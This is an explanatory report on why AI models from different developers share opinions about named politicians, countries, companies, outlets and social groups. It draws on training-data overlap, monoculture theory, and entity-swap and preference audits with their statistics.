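# Shared opinions about people, organizations and groups in AI models from different developers

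## What it means for models to share an opinion

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers, the companies and institutes that train these models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. People use the models to summarize news, compare products, check suppliers and read up on candidates. In these tasks, the models judge named parties, which are the people, organizations, countries and social groups that a question mentions by name.

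Models from different developers often judge the same people, organizations and groups in the same way. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tested sixteen models from Meta, Alibaba, Cohere and Mistral and found a shared bias towards left-wing politicians, rich Western countries and Western companies. A bank that asks a second vendor's model about a borrower may therefore get the same answer as it got from the first.

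Here, a model has an "opinion" of a named person, organization or group when its outputs about them lean one way across many questions and wordings. Two models share an opinion when their outputs lean in the same direction, or when they rank a list of people, organizations or groups in nearly the same order. The term does not imply that a model holds beliefs.

### Training in stages

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The developer assembles a web corpus (a collection of text from the internet), adds books, code and other material, and trains the model to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one). After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token a little more likely. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the text alone came to more than 10 trillion tokens. At this stage, the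 model's associations with names like Toyota or Sweden come from the words that surround them in the corpus, since nobody tells the model what to think of them.

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, since a question on a web page can be followed by either.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. These stages use far less text than pretraining, but they can still change opinions. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) compared two assistants built on the same base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Meta had post-trained one, and DeepSeek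 had fine-tuned the other on outputs of its own R1 model. The two differed markedly in which news outlets and other sources they preferred. This is only one pair of small models, but it shows that assistants with the same base model can have different preferences.

### The text that developers have in common

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a small nonprofit that copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away. Its archive goes back to 2008 and held more than 9.5 petabytes when the Mozilla Foundation (2024) described it. The January 2026 crawl alone contains 2.30 billion pages, according to Purdue RCAC (2026), a university computing centre that hosts a copy.

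The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summary should list all large public datasets. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists only one, Common Crawl. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also names Common Crawl. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group that grades these summaries, notes in its evaluation *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic describes no other individual dataset.

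Wikipedia is almost certainly part of the shared training data too, since its text is free to copy and any crawler can reach it, but its use is less well documented. Metavert's *Wikipedia vs Common Crawl* lists nearly every major model as trained on both Wikipedia and Common Crawl, but OpenAI's filing mentions only "reference materials".

Two developers could both use Common Crawl and still have trained on rather different pages, because developers filter the raw crawl by their own rules to remove abuse, spam and bad prose. Common Crawl lists Google's C4, the Falcon developers' RefinedWeb and Hugging Face's FineWeb among the filtered datasets, and PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* puts the number of such datasets at more than fifty.

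Outsiders cannot tell how different the developers' training data is. AIAL reviewed the EU filings in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and found that most developers named Common Crawl without giving the version, and that none listed the websites its own crawler had visited. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU template calls for such a list, covering the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. OpenAI gave only categories, such as "legal and government resources". Maynard adds in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that developers report on the form whether they used a kind of source but not how much of it, and that nobody audits their answers.

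*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that developers' average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, with training data among the most opaque subjects. Developers withhold this data partly to protect trade secrets and partly because of copyright. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) points out that developers who train on unlicensed text can hardly share it, and that legal complaints have already forced public datasets offline.

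The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) names and links the datasets behind its model Apertus 1.5, including a descendant of FineWeb. AIAL's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives that summary an A+ for usefulness, compared with a D+ for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4. It also counts 46 models that should have a summary but don't. For the models that most people use, the public record shows a common source but not the size of the overlap, so researchers have to infer the overlap's effects from how the models behave.

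### Evaluative bias

Evaluative bias is a tendency to judge a named party better or worse than the evidence given to the model supports. One test sentence from Elbouanani and colleagues begins "Multiple executives at X were charged with widespread accounting fraud". The model has to grade the violation on a six-step scale from no violation to fraud, and the right grade is fraud regardless of which organization X is.

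Suppose a model answers "fraud" when X is PDVSA, the Venezuelan state oil company, and "major violation", two steps milder, when X is Google. Only the name changed, so it must have caused the difference. Researchers call this test an entity swap. These answers are invented, but they match the direction of the study's results. Among the 1,200 companies in the study, Google had the most favourable average score and PDVSA the least.

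Under this definition, a low opinion counts as bias only when it overrides text that already answers the question. If the sentence had reported only that X was late with its accounts, a reader's background knowledge of X would be fair evidence, and a lower mark for a company with a bad record might be good judgement. Elbouanani and colleagues concede that their scores may partly reflect knowledge of the world. TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima nuclear plant, also scores near the bottom, presumably because of the disaster there.

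### Three reasons for agreement

When two developers' models both think poorly of the same company, they may agree because the judgement is correct. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes will agree on the right answer to 81% of questions. For this reason, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, mainly count agreement on questions that both models get wrong. Opinions about named parties are harder to treat this way because often nobody can look up the right answer, such as how much more trust one newspaper deserves than another. The agreement expected from independent models then depends on a statistical assumption, called the null model, and the choice of null model can change the finding.

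Both models may instead have absorbed the same slant. If most web text about a country concerns its wars, any model that learns from the web will tend to associate the country with war, no matter who trains it or how carefully. Elbouanani and colleagues saw a similar effect in a task on humanitarian crises. The models systematically rated conflict regions as low in resilience, and the researchers attributed this to learned associations that outweighed the sentence the models were given. They did not link the effect to a particular training stage.

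Two models may also share an opinion because their developers trained them to answer alike. Companies that sell assistants to the same public have reason to give similar instructions to the people who rate answers, and raters with similar instructions will reward similar answers. Two models may agree about a politician only because both have learned to decline the question. More directly, a developer who trains a model on answers from another developer's model can copy its opinions along with its skills. OpenAI discloses that it generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with "specialized internal and third-party models", for purposes that include instruction following and safety, but it does not name the third parties.

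The three reasons are hard to separate in data. Khan and colleagues had twelve models from six providers choose between news outlets, and found that wherever the models had strong preferences, their rankings correlated strongly. They suggest shared web text as a potential cause, which may well be right. But the result is equally compatible with correct judgement, since some outlets do have higher standards than others, or with similar post-training, since none of the twelve was a base model.

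Why two models share an opinion matters to anyone who uses one to check the other. If the opinion is correct, their agreement is useful. If both learned the same slant from common text, the second model repeats the first one's error and makes it look confirmed. If the agreement comes from post-training, it may last only until one of the developers changes its guidelines.

### Monoculture and shared parts

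Researchers worried about shared judgement before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) define algorithmic monoculture as a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They show that it can do harm even without a shock comparable to a disease wiping out a uniform crop, the familiar fear about monoculture in farming.

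They model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms pick in random order, and each takes the highest candidate still available on its list. In the paper's illustration, a firm with its own ranking hires candidate B while its rival, using the algorithm, hires A. If both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second hires C.

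The trouble lies in that second pick. With a shared list, the second firm gets the list's runner-up. With a list of its own, it gets a fresh first choice, unless the rival has already taken that person. Let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the candidates whom the independent list puts first and second, and σ₁ the value of the rival's first choice. At equal accuracy, the second firm's expected gain from independence is

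E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1{π₁ ≠ σ₁}],

where the last factor is 1 if the two lists disagree about the top candidate and 0 if they agree. The gain is positive as long as a list's first choice is, on average, better than its second in the cases of disagreement.

As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses it does equally well by using it too or by ranking candidates itself. If both firms use the algorithm at that point, neither gains by going back to its own ranking alone, but each would do better if both went back, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate still, each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, yet the two firms hire weaker candidates on average than they would with independent rankings.

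The theorem establishes that such an algorithm exists for any level of human accuracy, but a nearly perfect shared algorithm would do no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight bound on the loss in a different hiring model and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open how large the loss is in other models of monoculture. Unlike job candidates, opinions remain available to others after someone adopts them. But the value of a fresh ranking carries over to opinions, because consulting the same list twice adds no information.

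Users of GPT and users of Claude rely on different algorithms, so the strict definition does not cover them. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) widens it to include systems built in similar ways. The paper's component-sharing hypothesis is that if decision-makers' systems share parts, such as training data or an underlying model, they will tend to fail the same individuals or groups. To measure this, the paper divides the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the failures were unrelated. For example, if two lenders' systems each fail 10% of applicants and their failures are unrelated, we would expect 1% of applicants to be failed by both. If both systems actually fail the same 4% of applicants, the ratio is 4.

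They used credit and census records to test the effect of sharing training data, with a separate model for each prediction, such as whether someone has a job or health insurance. The models either all learned from records of the same people or each learned from different people in the same population. Sharing data generally raised the ratio, though not in every run. Error rates stayed almost identical, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

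The results for sharing an underlying model were less consistent. On photographs of faces, systems built on the image model CLIP failed less uniformly than systems trained from scratch, contrary to the prediction. Bommasani and colleagues conjecture that CLIP's much broader web data kept the systems built on it from picking up the quirks of the small face dataset. If so, which data the systems share and how it relates to the task matter more than sharing itself.

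The converse claim, that different developers guarantee different mistakes, has even weaker support. Kim and colleagues describe it as an assumption with little large-scale evidence behind it. In their data, models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but so did pairs of highly accurate models, even when company and architecture differed. Coming from different developers is therefore weak evidence that two models' opinions are independent. This raises the questions of how much models from different developers agree about named parties beyond what correct answers would produce, why they agree, and what someone who has consulted one developer's model gains by consulting another's.

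## Judgements that models from different developers share

Models from different developers favor or disfavor many of the same well-known names. The broadest evidence is the entity-swap audit by Elbouanani and colleagues, which covers politicians, countries and companies. Other researchers have studied news outlets, journals, shops, famous people and religious groups with other methods. The strength of the models' preferences depends a good deal on the question, and for countries the direction can also change.

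### How the audit works

The researchers assembled 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies. They chose politicians who appear often in a large archive of news articles, and balanced the list across seven positions from far left to far right. The companies are spread evenly over ten industries and six world regions. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to propose the companies, and found no errors in the 200 they checked by hand.

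The models perform four tasks for each kind of name. For countries, they judge the credibility of an action, the severity of a humanitarian situation and the seriousness of a breach of international law. For politicians, they judge policy intent, misconduct and leadership. For companies, they judge financial risk, product quality and regulatory violations. The fourth task is the same for all three kinds, and asks whether a sentence is positive, neutral or negative about the name in it.

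GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 sentences for each task, with an X in place of the name and enough evidence to determine the right answer. Sixteen models then labelled every sentence with each name in place of the X, in English, Russian and Chinese, under four versions of the instructions, producing about 1.9 billion judgements.

The researchers recorded the probability that a model assigned to each possible label, which shows small shifts that the final label would hide. They gave each label k a weight wₖ, higher for better labels. The raw score of a name e in sentence j is the average weight that the model's probabilities imply:

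s(e, j) = Σₖ wₖ · P(k | e, j)

Some sentences describe good conduct and others describe fraud, so raw scores from different sentences are not comparable. The next step compares each name with all the others in the same sentence:

δ(e, j) = (s(e, j) − μⱼ) / σⱼ

Here μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores across all names in sentence j. A name's score for a task is the average of δ over that task's sentences, and its overall score is the average over the four tasks.

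Take an invented case with the weights +1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −1 for negative. With Sweden in the sentence, a model gives these labels the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so the raw score is 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6. The sentence is bad news for whichever country it names, and the average country scores −0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Sweden's normalized score is therefore (−0.6 + 0.70) / 0.05 = +2. (The audit itself uses the weights 3, 2 and 1. This adds 2 to every raw score and to the mean, so the normalized score stays the same.)

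Sweden scores two standard deviations above the average country, but the model still gives "negative" by far the highest probability of any label. A high normalized score can therefore reflect a small change in the model's judgement. The scores are also relative, averaging zero across the names in each sentence, so they would show no bias in a model that judged all countries too harshly.

### Where the sixteen models lean

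The table gives the main group differences that Elbouanani and colleagues report, averaged over models, languages and instructions. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' mean scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Comparison | Mean of first group | Mean of second group | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, centre-left and centrist politicians vs right and far right | +0.040 | −0.052 | 0.96 |
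| Female vs male politicians | +0.075 | −0.019 | 0.99 |
| Western industrialized countries vs Global South | +0.277 | −0.053 | 1.94 |
| Western companies vs Global South companies | +0.045 | −0.023 | 0.60 |
| Retail companies vs other companies | +0.054 | −0.006 | 0.52 |

Pharmaceutical, real estate and defence companies score below average, with a mean of −0.044 and a d of −0.41.

The gap between left and right politicians has a large effect size (d) because most politicians' average scores lie very close together, but it amounts to less than a tenth of a standard deviation in a typical sentence. The models separate left from right quite reliably, but the difference would seldom change a label for an ordinary member of parliament.

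The lean is much stronger for the names at the extremes. Among politicians, Donald Trump (−0.87), Silvio Berlusconi (−0.63) and Marine Le Pen (−0.52) have the lowest scores, and Jacinda Ardern (+0.55), Alexei Navalny (+0.50) and Joe Biden (+0.37) have the highest. Among countries, Sweden scores highest at +0.62, just above Denmark, Norway, Switzerland and Finland, while North Korea (−1.26), the Gaza Strip (−1.01) and Syria (−0.91) score lowest. Among companies, Google (+0.82) and Microsoft (+0.69) score highest, and PDVSA (−0.59) and Zimbabwe Defence Industries (−0.54) score lowest.

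These averages hide some reversals between tasks. Israel averages +0.149 on three of the country tasks but −0.427 on breaches of international law. On that task the models also tend to label the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia more harshly, and Ukraine and Taiwan more mildly. Far-right politicians score slightly above the rest on leadership but badly on policy intent, where the models tend to see populism or lobbying. The models rate European companies well on quality but badly on regulatory violations, and African companies show roughly the opposite pattern. "Pro-Western" is a fair summary of the averages, but a bank that uses a model only to flag violations could get results biased against European firms.

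The shared lean makes the models less accurate for some names. The researchers measure accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a label or applies one wrongly. North Korea's F1 is 0.10 below the average country's, and 0.16 below on the credibility task. Accuracy also falls for favoured names such as Navalny, whose F1 is 0.03 below average. Most names stay close to the average. Replacing all names with X removes any difference in treatment between them, but it did not noticeably improve overall accuracy.

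### How much of this is agreement between developers

Nine of the sixteen models come from Alibaba, five from Meta, and one each from Cohere and Mistral, so the audit mainly compares a Chinese developer with an American one. Models from these two developers agree closely. All sixteen models score left-wing and centre-left politicians above right-wing and far-right ones, and the richest fifth of countries above the poorest fifth. They also rank industries similarly.

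The strength of the lean varies more. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters stays close to zero on politics, while Alibaba's Qwen3 with 14 billion is among the most polarized models on every kind of name. The direction sometimes differs too, as Llama 3 8B and some Qwen3 models rate African companies neutrally or slightly favourably. The researchers compare groups of names across model families but do not report how closely Meta's full ranking of 1,200 companies matches Alibaba's, so two developers' models could share the broad pattern and still differ on many individual firms.

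Larger models showed stronger bias than smaller ones, with average absolute bias scores of 0.105 and 0.076, a small effect (d = 0.29). Elbouanani and colleagues also found much stronger bias in English (0.203) than in Chinese (0.085) or Russian (0.088), but the models favored the same groups in all three languages. Names from a country did not score higher when the models were asked in that country's language. Russian names averaged −0.031 in Russian and 0.001 in English, and Chinese names also scored lower in Chinese. The researchers take this as a sign that the models carry over associations from English text. Their best evidence is Cohere's Aya, which was trained partly on translated English data and is about as biased in other languages as in English.

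Models seem to behave differently when they give advice. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) reports that when models score countries for university applications, travel and relocation, they often favour the countries where people speak the language of the question. The effect was strong for university applications in countries with a single language other than English, and it appeared in East Asia for travel and relocation. The two results are compatible because the language of a question can be relevant to advice, but it gives no reason to favour a country in a sentence about a broken treaty. A question in Japanese about where to study suggests that the person asking speaks Japanese, which is a sensible reason to recommend Japan.

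The pattern could have come from the way GPT-5.1 writes sentences, so the researchers masked the names in real sentences from news articles, tweets, financial texts and fact-checks and scored the same entities again. Across seven models and three languages, the correlation between scores from the real and generated sentences ranged from 0.57 to 0.98, and more than four in five of the values were at least 0.80. This is good evidence against that explanation, although GPT-5.1 had rewritten the real sentences that gave away a gender, a place or a policy. Both tests used single sentences, and nobody yet knows whether a full article would weaken or strengthen the effect of a name.

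Some of the agreement about obscure politicians may come from their names rather than their politics. When the researchers looked for the pairs of politicians whom the models treated most alike, they mostly found people with the same first name, such as Rafael Palacios and Rafael Aguilar. A model that knows little about a person seems to rely on the name, so two developers' models could agree about someone neither has learned anything about.

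### Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The audit leaves out GPT, Claude and Gemini because billions of queries to commercial vendors would have cost too much. Its newest model dates from April 2025. An earlier, smaller audit by the same group, *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu, 2025), tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, in six languages. It inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European news. All seven models rated centrist and left-wing politicians more favourably than right-wing and far-right ones. The pattern was again stronger in larger models, and weaker in Russian, Arabic and Chinese than in English, French and Spanish.

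As a control in that audit, the researchers had GPT-4 invent a person of the same gender, birth year and country for each politician, then repeated the test with the invented names. Most of the difference between left and right disappeared, so the models react to who these politicians are and not only to the kind of name they have. A small difference remained, because the models rated women's names a little higher and Russian and other non-Western names a little lower.

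*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) covers many more commercial models and analyses their free-form writing. Twenty chat models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, wrote short texts about 290 public figures, most of them American politicians, judges and journalists. The prompts were neutral, such as a request for the most important facts about a senator. GPT-4o-mini then rated each text as negative, neutral or positive towards the person. The chat models tended to write more positively about figures on the left than about those on the right.

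GPT-4o-mini alone rated all the texts, which is a weakness. If it rates praise of a Democrat as more positive than the same praise of a Republican, it will find a left-wing lean in all twenty models even if they have none. Rozado avoids this problem with another measure, which counts two-word phrases that one party uses much more than the other in Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "balanced budget" for Republicans. By this measure, too, the writing of all twenty models was closer to that of Democrats. But the texts in this test included policy recommendations as well as portraits of people, and Rozado acknowledges that the Democrats' phrases may be more common in everyday English.

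Rozado also combines four measures of political lean into one ranking of the twenty models. Google's Gemma 1.1 with 2 billion parameters ranks as the least biased and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the most, so two models from one developer can differ more on this measure than models from different developers.

### The same text under another name

Khan and colleagues tested whether a source's name changes what models choose to read or buy. They used twelve models from OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the news test, a model saw two versions of a story credited to different outlets and chose which had higher journalistic standards. In the research test, it saw two paraphrases of one abstract, credited to different journals or conferences, and chose one for a university reading list. In the shopping test, it chose between online shops offering the same product at the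 same price with the same description.

The researchers paired every source with every other source equally often and controlled for the order on the page. If the names had no effect on a model's choices, each source would win about half of its comparisons. The model's ranking orders the sources by the share of comparisons they win.

To compare two models' rankings, the researchers used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of sources. With C as the number of pairs that both models put in the same order and D as the number that they put in opposite orders, and leaving ties aside,

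τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

If one model ranks Reuters first, the BBC second and Fox News third, and another swaps the first two, the models agree on the order of two pairs and disagree on one. Kendall's τ is then (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Identical rankings give +1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

The models with strong preferences ranked the sources similarly, but the rankings from the smallest Llama and Qwen models correlated only weakly with all the others. This may reflect weak preferences rather than different opinions, since a model that is nearly indifferent between two newspapers will order them almost at random. As in the entity-swap audit, the larger models had stronger preferences.

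Some of these preferences seem to reflect real knowledge, since a person who knew the names would choose in much the same way. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about medicine but only 19% when they were about computer vision. Best Buy won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. Other results are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its usual name but only 53% under its handle on X.

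The researchers then tested the models on real articles collected by AllSides, a news site that shows left, centre and right coverage of the same event side by side. For each of 3,855 events, they gave each model all three articles and had it choose which one it would publish. They hid the outlets' names in some runs, showed them in others, and swapped them in others, so that a right-leaning article might appear under a left-leaning newspaper's name.

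Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, partly because of the outlets' names. When the names were swapped, the models chose right-leaning articles more often if they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The models still tended to pass over right-leaning articles when the names were hidden, so the text also plays a part. Telling the models to disregard their preconceptions about outlets changed little and sometimes made the preference stronger. The smaller models were again the exception, as they chose much the same articles whichever outlet was named.

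A second test asked models to choose between Amazon sellers, few of which are likely to appear in any model's training data, based on price, ratings and delivery time. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave more weight to price, and Mistral Nemo gave more to ratings. The models also followed instructions readily. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 Nano to look for a low price, it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time instead of 48%. If models agree about newspapers because of shared reputation, these are roughly the results one would expect when reputation is missing. The comparison is imperfect, though, because choosing a seller involves trade-offs that choosing between two versions of one story does not.

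### Asking models directly

Khan and colleagues also asked models directly which of two newspapers was better, but the answers were a poor guide to what the models chose when given articles or products to choose between.

The table shows how widely the sources' winning percentages spread around their average, measured as a standard deviation. A score of zero means that the names made no difference. A model that always ranked the sources in the same strict order would score about 29.

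| Model | News: asked directly | News: choosing an article | Shops: asked directly | Shops: choosing a product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini (OpenAI) | 29.0 | 18.1 | 27.9 | 18.3 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 29.2 | 19.6 | 28.1 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 28.7 | 21.1 | 23.0 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 28.4 | 19.0 | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Ministral 8B (Mistral) | 28.5 | 16.9 | 28.8 | 0.4 |

Ministral gave a firm opinion about nearly every pair of shops when researchers asked it directly, but the shop's name made almost no difference when it had to choose between two offers of the same product. GPT-4.1 Mini and Phi-4 acted on their stated opinions about shops, though less consistently. For news, all five models kept much of their preferences when choosing articles.

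One reason for the gap is that the researchers set the models to always give their most probable answer. A model that slightly favours one newspaper will then name it in every run, which makes the preference look strong. When the prompt includes two full articles, small differences in wording can easily outweigh such a slight preference.

A model's preference can also reverse between direct questions and actual choices. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher follower counts when choosing between articles. A comparison of developers based on direct questions about shops would show strong opinions in all five of these models, although three of them hardly act on those opinions.

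### Who is the greatest?

In *One world, one opinion?*, Goethals and Rhue (2024) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B open questions such as who is the greatest poet, the most influential economist or the most famous leader. They combined fifteen professions with five adjectives, translated the questions into the ten most widely spoken languages and asked each model every question five times, for a total of 11,250 answers. A program then picked out the names.

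For each of the fifteen professions, at least one person appears in more than two thirds of the answers, across all three models and all ten languages. Alan Turing appears in 96.4% of the answers about computer scientists, Adam Smith in 96.3% of those about economists, and Leonardo da Vinci in 93.2% of those about artists. Isaac Newton is the most frequent mathematician in every language. The most frequent political figure varies more. It is Gandhi in most languages, but Mao Zedong in Russian and Chinese, and Nelson Mandela in Urdu and Bengali.

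The researchers measure the concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all names for a profession come up equally often and approaches 1 as mentions concentrate on a single name. The coefficient was above 0.70 for all fifteen professions.

These figures overstate the agreement a little. An answer contains 5.8 names on average, so Turing's 96.4% means that nearly every answer mentions him, though not necessarily first. Some questions ask who is most famous, and models may agree on those simply because the answer is right. The figures also lack a human comparison. Goethals and Rhue propose a survey in each language as the next step, and it is quite possible that people around the world would name Einstein as often as the models do.

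The three models agree much less on names beyond the most famous few. GPT-4 produced 1,158 different names, Claude 1,023 and Llama 1,386. Together they produced about 2,400 different names, so more than half of the names were each produced by only one model. Errors in name recognition, such as splitting Tim Berners-Lee into two people, explain some of this, but probably not most of it. A student who asks models from two developers for the greatest writers will very likely get Shakespeare from both, but may get some different names further down the lists.

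### Religious and ethnic groups

Studies of social groups also find agreement, though often about where the imbalance lies rather than how large it is. *From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) tested three open-weight and three proprietary models on 12,000 Reddit posts originally written in English, Spanish, French or German. Many older tests use translated English sentences, which can miss local stereotypes. Religion produced the most lopsided choices in every model and language, ahead of race and gender. The proprietary models made less lopsided choices than the open-weight ones throughout.

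That result is consistent across six models, but two models can both be more lopsided about religion than about gender and still favour different religions. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to showing whether models favour the same groups. It compares the words that people and three models associate with a given word. People associated more positive words with "Christian" than with "Muslim", and the models followed this pattern to varying degrees. "African" consistently had less positive associations. The study covers only three models, and associating words is very different from making a decision about a person.

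### Preferences that change with the task

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious claim about shared preferences. They described 500 possible outcomes, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which they would prefer, two at a time. They used these choices to estimate how much each model values each outcome.

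Their statistical model treats the value of an outcome x as a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If x is worth one unit more than y and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or about 84%. The better a set of such values predicts a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

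Larger models had more coherent preferences. The largest had circular preferences, meaning that they preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, in less than 1% of the cases that the researchers sampled. The preferences of different model families also became more alike as the models became more capable. If the same is true of opinions about named people, organizations and groups, a second opinion from another developer's model would become less useful as models improve.

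Some of this convergence may come from the measurement. Small models answer inconsistently, which makes them look less alike than they are. Larger models answer more consistently, so their measured similarity will be higher even if their underlying preferences are no more alike. The weak correlations for the small models that ranked newspapers may also partly reflect this noise. In addition, most of the 500 outcomes are not about named parties.

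Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences held up when they varied the wording, the language and the order of the options. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that people rarely ask a model such a question by itself. People instead ask for a news article or a school essay, and a preference shows up in the text. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models the same questions as part of four writing tasks (a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script) and also without any task. The models were two versions of Llama, a Qwen, a Mistral and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

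One set of questions compared 15 countries, two at a time. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes or more beautiful people, and two were factual: which is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers compared the choices made in every pair of tasks. The choices differed significantly in 37% of these comparisons, against about 5% expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices varied most with the task, and the smaller Llama's varied least.

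On questions of taste, the Mistral, Qwen and Claude models leaned towards the Global South, whereas the earlier entity-swap audit found that GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the Global North. These results can both be true because the questions were very different. A model can rate Kenya's culture as more interesting than Switzerland's and still rate an identical policy announcement as less credible when it comes from Kenya. The entity-swap audit is more relevant to how models assess borrowers, because it more closely resembles an assessment.

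The gap between northern and southern countries in a ranking of 15 moved by 1.9 places on average from one task to another on questions of taste, but by only 0.4 on factual questions. The researchers also repeated the trade-offs from the earlier work, such as how many lives in one region a model treats as equal to one life in another. These exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47 between tasks. The broad order of the outcomes stayed much the same, so a model that ranks one kind of outcome far above another will probably do so in any task. However, the exact numbers mean little outside the task that produced them.

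Compared with its own average across the tasks, each of the five models leaned more towards the Global South in the video script and more towards the Global North when it answered the bare question. An audit that uses only bare questions therefore measures models near the point where they lean most towards the Global North. Models from different developers can share opinions, and those opinions can also shift in the same way when the task changes. A user who compares one model's news article with another model's bare answer may see a difference caused by the task rather than by the developers.

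## Where developers' models disagree

Models from different developers also disagree, often along political lines. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and compared how favourable the descriptions were. They found differences between regions, between languages, and between companies in the same country. They collected all the answers in November and December 2024, from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 1.5 and DeepSeek V2.5, so the results describe models that are now two years old.

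### Portraits of political figures

The names come from Pantheon, a database of notable people drawn from Wikipedia. Buyl and colleagues kept people born after 1850 who had a Wikipedia summary in each of the six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). More than half of these people are politicians or soldiers. The rest include activists, diplomats, judges and business people, plus the most famous people from other occupations.

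The researchers questioned each model in two steps. They first asked it about a person, as an ordinary user might. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the model its own answer, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. For Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about American surveillance, Claude described the leaks, the criminal charges and the divided public opinion, and rated this description neutral. An advantage over asking directly about preferences is that the first step resembles real use.

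Each model rates the portraits it writes, so a gap between two models' ratings may come from differences in the portraits or in how the models rate them. Using a single model as the judge would have added that model's leanings to every rating, and having every model rate every portrait would have cost too much.

The researchers used GPT-4o to compare each portrait with the person's Wikipedia summary, and dropped the 14% that were refusals or did not match. They also removed people who were too obscure in a given language, which left 257,417 answers. These came from 77 combinations of model and language, since most models support only some of the six languages.

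To find patterns, the researchers had GPT-4 tag each person with political positions, such as support for human rights or a negative view of the United States. They adapted the 61 tags from the Manifesto Project, which codes party programmes. They spot-checked the tags but did not validate them systematically. Because the same tags apply to every model's scores, a wrong tag may obscure a pattern but is unlikely to create a difference between models.

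### Differences by region, language and company

Western models give relatively high ratings to people who stand for human rights, equality and minority groups, and relatively low ratings to Marxists and supporters of nationalization. Russian models rate Marxists and supporters of nationalization relatively highly. Chinese models give especially low ratings to China's critics. Models from Arab countries differ most from the rest, rating human rights advocates lower and people involved in corruption higher, but only two fairly small models represent the region.

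Asking the question in a different language produces similar differences. Answers in Chinese favour people who are positive about China, and answers in Russian are more critical of the West. English, French and Spanish answers resemble one another and favour advocates of equality, human rights and the environment.

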